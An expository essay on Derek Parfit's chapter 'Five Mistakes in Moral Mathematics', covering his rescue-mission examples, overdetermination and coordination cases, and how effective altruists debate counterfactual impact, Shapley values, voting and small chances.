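# Parfit's "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" and its influence on effective altruism

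## Parfit's question and his first rule: compare outcomes, not shares

"Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" is the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the first book by the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Parfit asks how much good or harm one person's act does when the result depends on the acts of thousands or millions of people together. He argues that people make five mistakes in answering this question. Some of the mistakes lead them to waste their help, and others give them an excuse for not helping at all. In 2009, two Oxford philosophers founded a charity that grew into effective altruism, a movement that tries to help others as much as possible with a given amount of money or time. Its members constantly have to estimate what one donation or one career achieves, and some of them cite Parfit's chapter when they argue about how to make these estimates.

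Parfit (1942–2017) studied history at Oxford and turned to philosophy only in 1966. A year later he won a fellowship at All Souls College, which he never left. He found it very hard to finish anything. Dancy (2020) recounts in *Derek Parfit* that the college extended his post only until 1984 and warned him that he would lose it if he had not published a substantial book by then. The result was *Reasons and Persons*, which in Dancy's judgement made him one of the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time.

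Part One of the book asks whether theories about how to act can defeat themselves. A theory can do this indirectly, since people who aim only at their own happiness may end up less happy than people who care about other things. Chapter 3 starts from a more direct kind of failure, in which everybody follows a theory successfully and everybody does worse by that theory's own standard. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but they serve ten years each if both confess and only two if both stay silent. Parfit thought real two-person cases were rare, because one person's choice usually affects how the other behaves later. That influence fades in a very large group, and he thought the many-person version was extremely common.

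Commuting is one of Parfit's examples. Each person gets to work faster by driving, but if all drive, each travels more slowly than if all take buses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten thousand people travel into a city. Driving saves the driver ten minutes compared with the bus, but each extra car delays everyone else by a fifth of a second. Each driver therefore saves ten minutes and delays the others by about 33 minutes in total. If all ten thousand drive, each saves ten minutes, loses 33 to the other cars, and arrives 23 minutes later than if all had gone by bus.

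Governments can solve some of these dilemmas with taxes or bans. Where they cannot, Parfit looks to four moral motives: trustworthiness, which lets people make and keep a joint promise; reluctance to be a free-rider; the Kantian habit of asking "What if everyone did that?"; and sufficient concern for other people. A common objection to relying on concern for others is that in a large group no single altruistic act makes a difference. On this view, an altruist who reasons clearly will still drive, because nobody notices one car among ten thousand.

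Parfit saw that this objection also undermines other reasons to contribute. If my contribution does nothing for anyone, I don't profit at other people's expense by withholding it, so my dislike of free-riding gives me no reason to contribute. Nor does the Kantian question, since I can rationally will that everyone withhold contributions they know to be useless. That leaves the joint promise, which large groups can seldom arrange. It therefore matters a good deal whether the claim that my contribution does nothing is true, and Parfit says flatly that it is false. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, adds that the concern was practical, since people use this reasoning to excuse themselves from acting on climate change or failing democracies.

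The five mistakes are:

1. The Share-of-the-Total View: crediting each member of a group with an equal fraction of what the group achieves.
2. Ignoring the effects of sets of acts: judging an act only by what that one act changes.
3. Ignoring small chances, even when the stakes are enormous or people run the same risk very many times.
4. Ignoring very small effects on very large numbers of people.
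5. Ignoring imperceptible effects on very large numbers of people.

The third, fourth and fifth mistakes on Parfit's list lie behind the claim that "one person makes no difference". Parfit starts with the Share-of-the-Total View. He argues that to tell whether an act made a difference, we should compare what happens if the person does it with what happens if they don't.

### The two rescue missions

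In the First Rescue Mission, a hundred miners are stuck in a shaft while flood water rises. A lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform and weigh down its levers. Four other people are available. You could join them, making five, or go elsewhere and save ten different people on your own. You know all of this, including that the other four will save the miners if you leave.

On the Share-of-the-Total View, five people who save a hundred lives save twenty each. That is more than the ten you could save elsewhere, so you should join them. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so if you join, the ten die and 100 people are saved instead of 110.

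A defender of shares could reply that joining shrinks everyone else's share, so you should subtract their losses from your own share. If you join, the other four's shares fall from 25 lives each to 20, a total loss of 20, which cancels your own share of 20. On this revised view, you should go and save the ten instead, which is right.

The Second Rescue Mission is a counterexample to the repaired view. Again a hundred lives are at stake and the mission needs four people, but this time only you and three others can go. If any of you stays away, all hundred die. You could instead save fifty other people on your own. Your share of the mission would be 25 lives, and joining wouldn't reduce anyone else's share, so the repaired view implies that you should save the fifty. Fifty more people would then die than if you had joined the mission. To get this case right, the view must also count what your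 joining adds to the others' shares. Without you their shares are zero, and with you they are 25 each, so you add 75 to your own 25, for a total of a hundred.

| Choice | Plain share | After the first revision | After the second revision | Lives saved in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mission: join | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| First mission: go elsewhere | 10 | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| Second mission: join | 25 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
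| Second mission: go elsewhere | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A line of algebra shows what the two revisions have done. Let *T* be the number of lives the mission saves with you in a group of *n*, and *U* the number it saves without you. Your share is *T/n*. The others' shares add up to *T − T/n* if you join and to *U* if you do not. Your share plus the change in theirs is

*T/n + (T − T/n) − U = T − U*.

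Under the doubly revised view, the size of the group no longer matters, only the number of lives the mission saves with you minus the number it saves without you. Parfit therefore says that this view is no longer a version of the Share-of-the-Total View. Chappell likewise concludes that dividing a total by the number of people who helped adds nothing to the decision.

Many readers are bothered that each of the four rescuers in the second mission counts as saving all hundred lives, because the individual totals then add up to four hundred. Parfit did not regard this as an objection. He says that each rescuer does save the hundred, though with the others' help. Whether praise or credit should add up to the number of lives saved is a separate dispute.

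### The rule and what it does to the word "benefit"

Parfit then drops shares and states the rule as (C6). In plain words, the act that benefits people most is the one that leaves people with the greatest total of benefits minus losses. You apply the rule by working out everything that people would later gain and lose if you did each act open to you, then comparing the totals. It does not matter how many other people's acts also help produce those gains.

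The C in (C6) stands for Consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, or the best expected outcome. But Parfit intends (C6) for everyone who thinks that helping people is at least part of what we morally ought to do. Someone who believes that promises or rights sometimes take priority can still use the rule to find out which act would help most.

(C6) departs from everyday speech in two ways. When I say that I benefited you, people usually take me to mean that I was the chief or immediate cause of something good that happened to you. Under (C6), I can benefit you even if my act is only a remote part of the cause, as long as you would have gone without the benefit had I acted otherwise.

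The rule also implies that some acts we would ordinarily call benefits are not. Suppose you can save either J's life or K's arm. You know that if you don't save J, someone else certainly will, and that nobody else can save K's arm. In the ordinary sense, saving J's life would benefit him far more than saving K's arm would benefit K. Under (C6), saving J doesn't benefit him, because he would live either way, so you should save K's arm. Parfit admits that this revises the meaning of "benefit", and claims only that the ordinary meaning is the wrong one to use when deciding what to do. That seems right, since choosing to save J would leave K without an arm and J no better off.

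The calculation is easy in both missions because you know exactly what the other rescuers will do. If one of the other four were unavailable in the first mission, the case would resemble the second. A hundred people would die if you went elsewhere, where you could save only ten, so under (C6) you should now join the mission. Anyone who uses (C6) outside a thought experiment has to estimate what other people would do, and the reliability of the answer depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

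### Effective altruism's measure of impact

William MacAskill, who co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009, defines effective altruism as using evidence and reason to find out how to "benefit others as much as possible", and then acting on the answer (quoted in *Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem*). In *Doing Good Better* (2015), he writes that what counts is "not who does good but whether good is done" (quoted at the start of the forum post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*). On his measure, the good you achieve is how things turn out when you act minus how they would have turned out without you. Effective altruists call this difference counterfactual impact, and it is the same quantity as *T − U*. MacAskill also gives readers five questions to ask about any cause. The fourth, as listed by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, is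 "What would have happened otherwise?"

MacAskill (2013) had already applied the idea to careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. In his example, a graduate called Sophie takes a job with a charity and saves ten lives a week. Such jobs are competitive, so if Sophie had declined, the charity would have hired someone almost as good, who might have saved nine. The difference Sophie makes is one life a week. The case has the same structure as Parfit's First Rescue Mission, except that the substitute is slightly less effective.

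80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill also co-founded, teaches the same method. One example in its article *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* is a fundraiser who brings in £1,000. Total giving stays at roughly the same fraction of national income from year to year, so most of that money would probably have gone to some other charity. The fundraiser does good only if the charity that receives the money uses it better than the other charity would have.

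The organisation later changed its mind about how often substitutes turn up. It had once used the example of a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations and so, naively, seems to save a hundred lives. Todd (2015), in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, reports that when someone turns down a skilled job, often nobody suitable fills it, and that 80,000 Hours therefore now puts less weight on replaceability. In Parfit's terms, Todd had found that many jobs look more like the second mission than the first, which changed the advice to individuals but not the principle behind it.

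### How much of this came from the chapter

The similarity between (C6) and counterfactual impact does not show that one came from the other. MacAskill's paper on careers has no work by Parfit in its reference list, and the 80,000 Hours article does not mention him. The idea in both could have come from elsewhere. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* treats counterfactual impact as a basic tool of economics that effective altruism adopted. 80,000 Hours illustrates it with a crime-prevention programme whose participants did worse than a control group, and social scientists ordinarily evaluate policy by making such comparisons.

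Parfit had ties to the effective altruism movement. The forum post *David Edmonds's biography of Parfit is out* quotes the 2023 biography, in which Edmonds calls Peter Singer the movement's intellectual father and Parfit its grandfather. Edmonds also records a joke that anyone who came to work for Giving What We Can had to own a copy of *Reasons and Persons*. In 2014 Parfit signed Giving What We Can's pledge to give away a tenth of one's income, after arguing over the wording, and that July he took part in a conference on effective altruism at All Souls. He gave talks on the subject in 2015 and agreed in 2016 to act as an adviser.

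But the influence Edmonds describes concerns the far future. He says Parfit pressed the movement to look beyond present poverty to dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The EA Forum's *Derek Parfit*, an encyclopedia entry by members of the movement, likewise credits him with the argument at the end of the book that human extinction would be far worse than a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity. It does not mention chapter 3. The University of Oxford's *The Man From All Souls*, an article for alumni, describes effective altruism as a movement that "claimed to stem partly from his thought", which could refer to either argument.

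Course reading lists give firmer evidence of the chapter's own influence. In 2017 the philosopher Hilary Greaves taught Oxford undergraduates a course on the foundations of effective altruism. The syllabus, the Global Priorities Institute's *Foundational Issues in Effective Altruism (October 2017 Version)* (2017), lists "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" first among the core readings on whether individuals can make a difference. The revised list, the Global Priorities Institute's *Foundational Issues in Effective Altruism (October 2022 Version)* (2022), drops the chapter from that topic but keeps two of the four original core readings, including a 2011 paper by Shelly Kagan on the same problem.

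People in the movement also cite the chapter when someone proposes a different way of counting. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues for dividing credit among everyone who cooperates. In the discussion below it, a commenter objects that this method would lead people to do less good in the two rescue missions. The commenter refers readers to Parfit and notes that Toby Ord, the other founder of Giving What We Can, had recommended the chapter in an earlier debate. So at least one founder knew the argument and used it, though that debate took place after the movement had adopted its measure and can't show where the measure came from.

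*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post, accuses the philosopher Leif Wenar, a critic of MacAskill, of making Parfit's First Mistake. In its example, two people together save two lives. Neither could have saved anyone alone, and each would have acted whatever the other did. According to the post, each should count two lives, not one. This is correct for either person's decision, because two people would have died if either had stayed at home.

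## When several people produce one result: overdetermination, coordination and credit

Suppose a third person had joined those two rescuers, and any two of the three could have saved both lives. No single rescuer was needed, so (C6) implies that none of the three benefited anyone, although together they saved two people. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it would still have occurred if any one contributor had not acted. Such cases are awkward for any rule that judges an act by the difference it makes, and more so when the effect is a death.

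### The two gunmen and the full water-cart

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, begins with Case One, in which X and Y shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference given the other, so under (C6) neither X nor Y harms the man. If an act can be wrong only because of what that one act changes, neither of them has done anything wrong, which is absurd.

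Parfit keeps (C6), which some readers would give up at this point, and rejects the other assumption, that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act count. He calls this assumption the Second Mistake and replaces it with (C7), according to which an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Likewise, an act that benefits no one may be what a person ought to do because it is one of a set that together benefit people.

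(C7) needs a test of who belongs to the set. In Case Two, X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that kills painfully within minutes, and Y, who would have killed him anyway, kills him painlessly before the poison works. X and Y together harm him, so both act wrongly. In Case Three the poison is the same, but Y kills the victim only because the victim is about to die, and as an unavoidable side effect of saving someone else. Parfit thinks that Y does what he ought to do, since the victim is no worse off and another person lives. X is the real murderer, even though Y did the killing, because Y would have left the victim alone if X had not poisoned him.

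In Case Three, too, the victim would have lived if X and Y had both acted differently. A test that required only this would put Y in the guilty group. Parfit points out that it would also put Fred Astaire there, since the victim would have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. His rule (C8) therefore counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently. That group is X alone in Case Three, and X and Y in the other two cases.

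(C8) works less well for helpers. In the Third Rescue Mission, five people stand on a platform that needs only four to raise the hundred miners. Any two of the five could have prevented the rescue by staying away, so there are ten smallest groups and no way to choose between them.

Parfit addresses such cases with another example. A thousand altruists have each poured a pint of water into a cart, which will carry it to a thousand wounded men in the desert. The cart is full when you arrive with one more pint. If you pour it in, a pint runs down the drain, so you plainly have no reason to pour. Yet once you have poured, the wounded men would have drunk just as much if any one of the altruists had kept his water, so your pint no longer differs from theirs in its effects. The difference lies in what each person had reason to believe, since the others had no reason to expect you, whereas you could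 see that the cart was full. Parfit concludes (C13) that a person who believes that a group of helpers is already too large, or would be if he joined, has no moral reason to join. A group is too large if one or more members could have held back without reducing the benefit.

Parfit states (C13) only for groups that help. An altruist who sees that the cart is full may keep his water, but (C7) does not similarly permit a gunman to fire when he knows that the other man will. Most people would welcome this difference, but it is hard to derive from consequences, since one more act changes nothing in either case.

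### A table with two peaks

Parfit's other evidence against the Second Mistake comes from coordination problems, in which the best act for each person depends on what the others do. Two people each choose between A and B:

| | You do A | You do B |
|---|---|---|
| I do A | Second-best | Bad |
| I do B | Bad | Best |

In *What We Together Ought to Do*, Dietz (2016) traces the case to a 1965 article by the philosopher Allan Gibbard and illustrates it with a story. Two industrialists each own a stock of a chemical that could reverse global warming. If both release their stocks (B), they reverse the warming. If both refuse (A), warming kills millions. If only one releases their stock, the chemical stays too thin in the air to neutralise itself, and the result is far worse than warming.

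Suppose both refuse. Each has done the best he could, given the other's refusal, and millions die. Parfit's 1984 remedy, (C9), says that doing the best act available to you is not always enough. It says you should also ask whether you belong to a group that could have done better, and if you could have persuaded the group to act, you ought to have done so.

### The 1988 draft

Four years later, Parfit withdrew his charge that people ignore what they together do. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough, unfinished draft that he never published, he writes, "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He now thinks that we never need to appeal to the effects of sets of acts, because the effects of single acts are enough.

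The argument starts from two senses of "right". An act is objectively right if you ought to do it given all the relevant facts, and subjectively right if you ought to do it given what you have reason to believe. Parfit adapts an example from the legal philosopher Donald Regan. Miners are trapped in one of two shafts, with even odds on each, and water is rising. Closing Gate 1 saves ten if they are in Shaft A and nobody if they are in Shaft B. Closing Gate 2 does the reverse. Closing Gate 3 saves nine in either case. The expected numbers of lives saved are five, five and nine, so you should close Gate 3. You can be certain that this is not objectively right, since one of the other gates would have saved ten. Parfit says that subjective rightness is what matters when we decide what to do or whom to blame.

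Regan had argued in a 1980 book that the two-peaked table shows a flaw in act consequentialism, the version of the theory that assesses acts one at a time, because two people can both satisfy the theory and still miss the best outcome. Parfit answers that your choice is part of my circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when we ask what we should do. If both industrialists refuse, each acts rightly but the two together act wrongly, much as people who are each weak can be strong together. This judgment is about objective rightness, so it does not imply that anyone is to blame.

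The choice in the table is easy for two people to coordinate. The best outcome is the obvious one to aim for, so each should expect the other to aim for it. Even someone who thinks the other is equally likely to do A or B should do B, because a half chance of the best outcome is worth more than a half chance of the second-best. Coordination is harder in a case Parfit imagines, where two rescuers cannot communicate and have three options. If both choose the first they save nine people, if both choose the second or both choose the third they save ten, and if their choices differ they save nobody. They should both choose the first option, because it is the only one that stands out.

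He then applies the same scheme to the gunmen by picturing outcomes as points on a map, with better outcomes on higher ground. A person acts wrongly if he could have reached higher ground by himself. Two industrialists who both refuse are on a lower peak, and either would go downhill by moving alone. Two gunmen who both fire are in a flat valley. If only one holds his fire, the victim still dies, so the ground stays level. In both cases only the pair can reach the top. But a gunman who holds his fire does no harm, and he saves the victim if the other happens to do the same. So if there is the slightest chance that Y will hold his fire, X ought to hold his.

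This lets Parfit condemn most real gunmen individually. If neither knew about the other, each had every reason to think that his bullet would kill a man who would otherwise live. If they planned the killing together, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing to it. The remaining case is two men who made no plan and are each certain that the other will shoot. Parfit can say only that these men's motives may deserve blame, because he has given up the claim that each shot is wrong in itself.

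That is a real drawback, though how often it arises depends on how often people can be that certain. Parfit mentions firing squads, and Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, thinks it quite possible that overfishing made the collapse of the cod stock inevitable whatever any one trawler did.

Petersson mainly discusses a dispute about the 1984 version. Frank Jackson had argued that consequentialists should keep making the Second Mistake because, if the victim dies anyway, X's restraint changes only who kills him, and consequentialists do not care about that. Ben Eggleston defended (C7) against Jackson but accused Parfit of inconsistency. He thought that (C7) gives moral weight to merely taking part, which was Parfit's reason for rejecting the Share-of-the-Total View. Petersson replies that X's shot is wrong because it starts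 a process that tends to kill, not because X takes part. The same tendency puts the shot in the guilty set. This answer keeps Fred Astaire out of that set, but it requires consequentialists to count against X a death that would have happened without him.

Dietz objects to the draft from the opposite side. He thinks the industrialists, as a pair, have decisive reason to release their chemicals, and that no claim about either man alone captures this. But he holds that a person has a reason to do their part only if others will do theirs, since a lone release would be a catastrophe. He concludes that a group's reasons to do good never change what its members individually ought to do. He and the later Parfit therefore agree on the practical question.

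### Did the donor save the boy?

Near the end of the draft, Parfit remarks that blame does not come in a fixed quantity. If two people murder one man, each is not merely half as blameworthy as a lone murderer would be. The same question about praise became a public dispute in March 2024, when *WIRED* published Leif Wenar's attack on effective altruism, *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*. Wenar pictures a Malawian boy whom a donor has supposedly saved by paying for a bed net. He asks whether the donor "really deserve[s] all the credit" for saving the boy's life. He adds that the net's inventors also made a difference, as did the boy's mother, who chose to trust the aid workers and use the net.

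The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* calls dividing credit equally among contributors Parfit's First Mistake and offers new cases against it. In one, you can either get someone to ask a friend to pull three children out of ponds, or buy a rope from a vending machine and pull out two yourself. If three people share the credit for saving three lives, your share is one, so this view implies that you should buy the rope and let an extra child drown. In another case, you pay $100 for a courier to deliver a life-saving medicine. The view gives you all the credit if the courier is a robot but only half if the courier is a person, though the patient recovers either way.

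A reader of the post objected that Wenar was talking about assigning credit, whereas Parfit was talking about deciding what to do. That is a fair reading of the quoted passage, which is about what the donor deserves. Wenar's follow-up, *Open Letter to Young EAs*, set off a similar argument on the EA Forum. One participant thought that Wenar had noticed, in a confused way, a real danger of overstating impact when many people work together. Another did not find that idea in the text. A third pointed out that, in ordinary English, several people can save the same life. If I perform the Heimlich manoeuvre on a choking man, I save him, and so do Henry Heimlich and the person who taught me, even though adding up the lives each of us saved would give more than the number of survivors.

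A donor can therefore truthfully say that her gift saved the boy if he would have died without it, but she cannot infer that she saved him alone. Anyone who argued that the gift was not worth making because the mother also helped rescue him would be making the First Mistake.

### Shapley values

Some effective altruists want a measure that does add up. Nuño Sempere's essay *Shapley values* proposes one from game theory, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, in every possible order. Each time, record how much the total rises when a given person arrives. That person's Shapley value is the average of these rises:

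*Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [V(those before i, plus i) − V(those before i)]*,

where *V* is what a group achieves without the rest. The values always add up to the total, and people in identical positions get identical amounts.

Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and each would have done so without the other. Each therefore had a counterfactual impact of zero, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. The Shapley value is better suited to assigning credit than to assigning blame. It would make each member of a ten-man firing squad responsible for a tenth of a death, and Parfit's remark about the two murderers counts against measuring blame in such fractions.

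Sempere also wants people to use Shapley values to make decisions. In his leading example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P needs both contributions. Sempere says that people who maximise counterfactual impact would therefore choose P and produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values would be 7.5 each for P and 10 each for the separate projects, so maximising Shapley value would lead them to fund Q and R.

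This doesn't follow, because Alice's counterfactual impact depends on what Bob does. If he gives to P, she adds 15 by also giving to P and 10 by funding Q. If he funds R, she adds 10 by funding Q and nothing by giving to P. The total is 15 if both give to P, 10 if only one does, and 20 if they fund Q and R, which is the same pattern as Regan's table. Counterfactual reasoning can keep them both giving to P, but it doesn't lead them to that outcome.

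A version with lives shows what is at stake. Four people can save a hundred lives if they all join one mission, or each can save fifty alone. The entries give the total number of lives saved:

| What the other three do | I join the mission | I go alone |
|---|---|---|
| Join the mission | 100 | 50 |
| Go alone | 150 | 200 |

If the others join, I should join, and if they go alone, I should go alone. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* rightly says of this case that I should join if the others will join whatever I do, though it gives the comparison as 200 against 100 when it is 100 against 50. The post also says that careful thought resolves every apparent counterexample to counterfactual reasoning. But a difficulty remains, because if all four join, each has acted rightly given what the others did, and a hundred people die whom the four could have saved.

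The Shapley value of joining is 25 lives, since each person arrives last, and so completes the mission, in a quarter of the possible orders. If all four people compared this with the 50 lives each could save alone, they would all go alone and save 200. But if the other three have already set off and won't turn back, the same comparison leads me to abandon 100 people to save 50. Parfit's Second Rescue Mission exposes this mistake. Toby Ord made the point in a comment on Sempere's essay, where he recommended Parfit's chapter. He suggested using Shapley values only while the other people's decisions are still "live", and treating settled decisions as part of the situation. When mine is the only live decision, the Shapley value and the counterfactual value are the same.

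Shapley values can mislead even when every decision is still open. In an example from the discussion of *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, three teams consider developing a vaccine. Each has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, a working vaccine is worth 8, and each attempt costs 2. One attempt yields an expected net gain of 2, and so do two attempts, but three yield only 1. Yet when all three teams take part, each has a Shapley value of one third, so teams that go ahead whenever their value is positive will all go ahead. A defender of Shapley values replied that each team should compare its value with its alternatives rather than with zero. Counterfactual reasoning correctly keeps the third team out, since it would add 1 at a cost of 2. But if every team assumes that the other two will go ahead, nobody makes a vaccine. The critic of Shapley values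 proposed that teams with the same goals should talk and agree on who does the work.

It is also hard to decide whom to count as a contributor. Sempere imagines a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders and so gets 500,000 more people vaccinated, using clinics that an Indian state has paid for. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity is credited with half of these vaccinations, at 40 cents each. If ten government bodies count separately, the charity's share falls to an eleventh and its cost per vaccination rises to $2.20, even though nothing in the clinics has changed.

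### "Someone else would do it"

Sempere's figures are still useful to donors as a warning about prices. Suppose saving a life takes a bed-net charity, an evaluator such as GiveWell to recommend it, Peter Singer to publicise it, and a donor with $5,000. If each of the other three has also spent $5,000, saving the life has cost $20,000 in total. The donor can ignore the others' spending, because it has already happened and her gift still decides whether someone lives. But a foundation that would have to pay for all four steps needs to count the full $20,000.

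Large funders can seldom treat one another's decisions as settled. When GiveWell estimated the value of its own grants, it asked whether they would lead the Global Fund, a large international health funder, to give less. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* criticizes this as treating a potential partner as an opponent. The estimate itself seems unobjectionable, since under (C6) other funders' reactions are among the consequences of a grant. But those consequences also include how other funders react next year, and a funder that always waits for others to pay may teach them to wait as well.

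"Someone else would do it" is sometimes a good reason. If another donor will certainly pay for the nets, I should give my money where nobody else will. It is a bad reason if I am only guessing that the other donor will pay, and it is never a reason to keep the money. It needs much more support as an excuse for harm. A fisherman who says that the stock will collapse even if he stops has to be sure that enough others will keep fishing, and that his own fishing encourages none of them. On Parfit's later view, if he would lose nothing by stopping, he should stop if there is even a slight chance that enough of the others will too. If he would lose his living, he has to weigh that loss against a very small chance of saving the stock.

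## Weighing very small chances: voting, buying, giving and the far future

A fisherman may have to weigh his living against a very small chance of saving the fish stock. Parfit thinks we should judge such choices by the expected benefit of an act, which is the size of the possible benefit multiplied by the chance that the act produces it. Many people would treat a very small chance as worth nothing, which Parfit calls the Third Mistake when the stakes are high or the risk recurs often.

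### One vote

Parfit's main example is an American presidential election. He reports that several writers agree on an estimate: a voter in a large state that could go either way has about one chance in a hundred million of deciding the result. One candidate, Superior, would be better for Americans on average than the other, Inferior, although a rich minority would lose. The country has 200 million people, so the expected benefit of a vote for Superior is

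*(average benefit per American × 200 million) ÷ 100 million = 2 × average benefit per American*.

Voting therefore does more good than it costs if Superior's victory would benefit the average American by more than half the cost of voting. If voting takes an hour that the voter values at $20, Superior's victory has to be worth only a little over $10 to the average American over a whole term. Parfit says he would have to be "pretty cynical" to doubt this. For a selfish voter, voting isn't worthwhile, because a hundred-millionth of her own gain is worth less to her than the hour.

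The sum assumes a close state and a voter who knows which candidate is better. For simplicity, Parfit also leaves out everyone outside the United States. A president's decisions about aid and war affect many foreigners, so the true stakes could be much larger.

Later estimates of the chance that one vote will decide a presidential election are mostly higher than Parfit's. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the chance that a state would be necessary for victory by the chance that its vote would then be tied. A week before the 2008 election, the result was about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote was most likely to be decisive. In a blog post with the same title, Gelman (2008) gave the national average as 1 in 60 million. For 2016, Gelman (2016) reported 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado. According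 to 80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*, Gelman's model gives 1 in 100 trillion in a safe state such as California, which is effectively zero.

Neyman (2024), in *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, used simulations by the forecaster Nate Silver. In those simulations, a shift of one percentage point towards Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania, or about 68,000 votes, raised her chance of becoming president by about two percentage points. Each vote therefore raised her chance by about 1 in 3.4 million. The race stayed close, and by the week before the election Neyman's estimate had risen to about 1 in a million.

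The philosopher Jason Brennan valued a vote at $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰, even in a competitive election in which the better candidate's victory was worth $33 billion. Barnett, in *Utilitarianism and Voting*, shows that this can't be right. Suppose there are 1,001 voters, so that your vote decides the election if the other thousand split evenly. The candidate who is behind in the polls has at least a 15 per cent chance of winning, and less than a 1 per cent chance of getting more than 600 votes. That leaves at least a 14 per cent chance that she gets from 500 to 600. An even split is the most likely of those 101 scores because it is closest to the forecast, so its chance is at least 14 per cent divided by 101, or about 1 in 720.

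The same argument works for any number of voters. Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023) likewise finds that the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than one in the number of voters, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. Since the number of voters roughly cancels the number of citizens who benefit, a vote in a close election does about as much expected good as giving one person the average benefit of a better government. Using Brennan's own figure for the stakes, Barnett calculates that this is worth at least $187.

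Effective altruists use these figures to compare voting with other ways of spending an hour. 80,000 Hours multiplies four years of federal spending, $17.5 trillion, by 1 in 10 million and concludes that a swing-state voter influences $1.75 million. Most of the budget would be the same under either candidate, so the expected amount a vote redirects is smaller. A more useful example from 80,000 Hours compares two parties' spending on foreign aid. If one would spend 0.5 per cent of national income and the other 0.3 per cent, a vote for the first moves an expected $17,800 into aid.

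The voter may also be wrong about who is better, and in a close election about half the other voters disagree with her. If she is 75 per cent sure, she has a 75 per cent chance of doing good and a 25 per cent chance of doing equal harm, so her vote is worth half as much as if she were certain. 80,000 Hours thinks a careful reader can be more reliable than the average voter, since many voters know little about policy or are not trying to choose what is best for the world. Barnett is more cautious, citing research showing that the people most active in politics tend to be the worst at explaining the other side's views.

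### The nuclear engineer

Parfit grants that people can reasonably disregard a one-in-a-million risk of causing a single death. But a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million people, which amounts to one expected death. Nor should the engineer ignore it if each of many components has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. If a hundred reactors have a thousand such components each, their operators run the risk 100,000 times a day, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent after ten days and 95 per cent after thirty.

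High stakes and many repetitions are separate reasons for counting a small chance, and repetition is easier to defend. Engineers who ignore a one-in-a-million risk will almost certainly cause a disaster if they run it millions of times, but almost certainly won't if they run it only once, however many people it endangers.

Chappell defends expected benefit by imagining a gamble taken many times. He says a 0.002 per cent chance of saving a million lives is worth twenty lives, because that is how many each gamble would save on average. But a person who gambles once will save either a million people or, 49,999 times out of 50,000, nobody. The long-run average is a good reason for a government to use expected benefits, since it takes many such gambles, but a weaker reason for someone who will take only one.

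The votes in one election are not separate trials, even when there are millions of them. If Superior wins by a single vote, every vote for her was decisive, but if she wins by a thousand, none was. Someone who votes in fifteen presidential elections, with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding each, has about a 1 in 670,000 chance of ever deciding one.

A better argument for counting the voter's chance is that small chances add up. On Neyman's figures, if 68,000 Pennsylvanians each ignore a 1 in 3.4 million chance of changing who becomes president, together they give up a two per cent chance, which nobody would call negligible. This argument covers any small chance that is part of a larger one. It does not cover a gamble to which nobody else contributes, but Parfit's principle does: "When the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored."

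### Chickens and customs

An election is a threshold case, in which most single acts change nothing but the one that brings the total to a certain number changes a great deal. In a 2011 paper on whether individuals make a difference, Shelly Kagan treats shopping the same way, as Peter Singer had earlier. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but one in 25 causes a farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know where she comes in the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is raised and killed, whatever the size of the crate.

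The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, and farms do not respond to every small change in orders. If a shop stocks 500 chickens a week, sells between 420 and 480, and will cut its order only if sales fall below 400, a customer who gives up chicken has practically no chance of affecting that order. Like a voter in California, she cannot estimate her own effect from the average.

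The average is a good guide only when the threshold could, for all the customer knows, be close. But this slack may not last, because a shop that throws away dozens of chickens every week is losing money. If it resets its stock to average sales plus a margin, each lost customer lowers that average and may reduce a later order. Over a year, the expected effect of giving up chicken is therefore probably much nearer to Kagan's figure than a single week would suggest. It is still somewhat lower, because weaker demand reduces the price, which leads other people to buy more.

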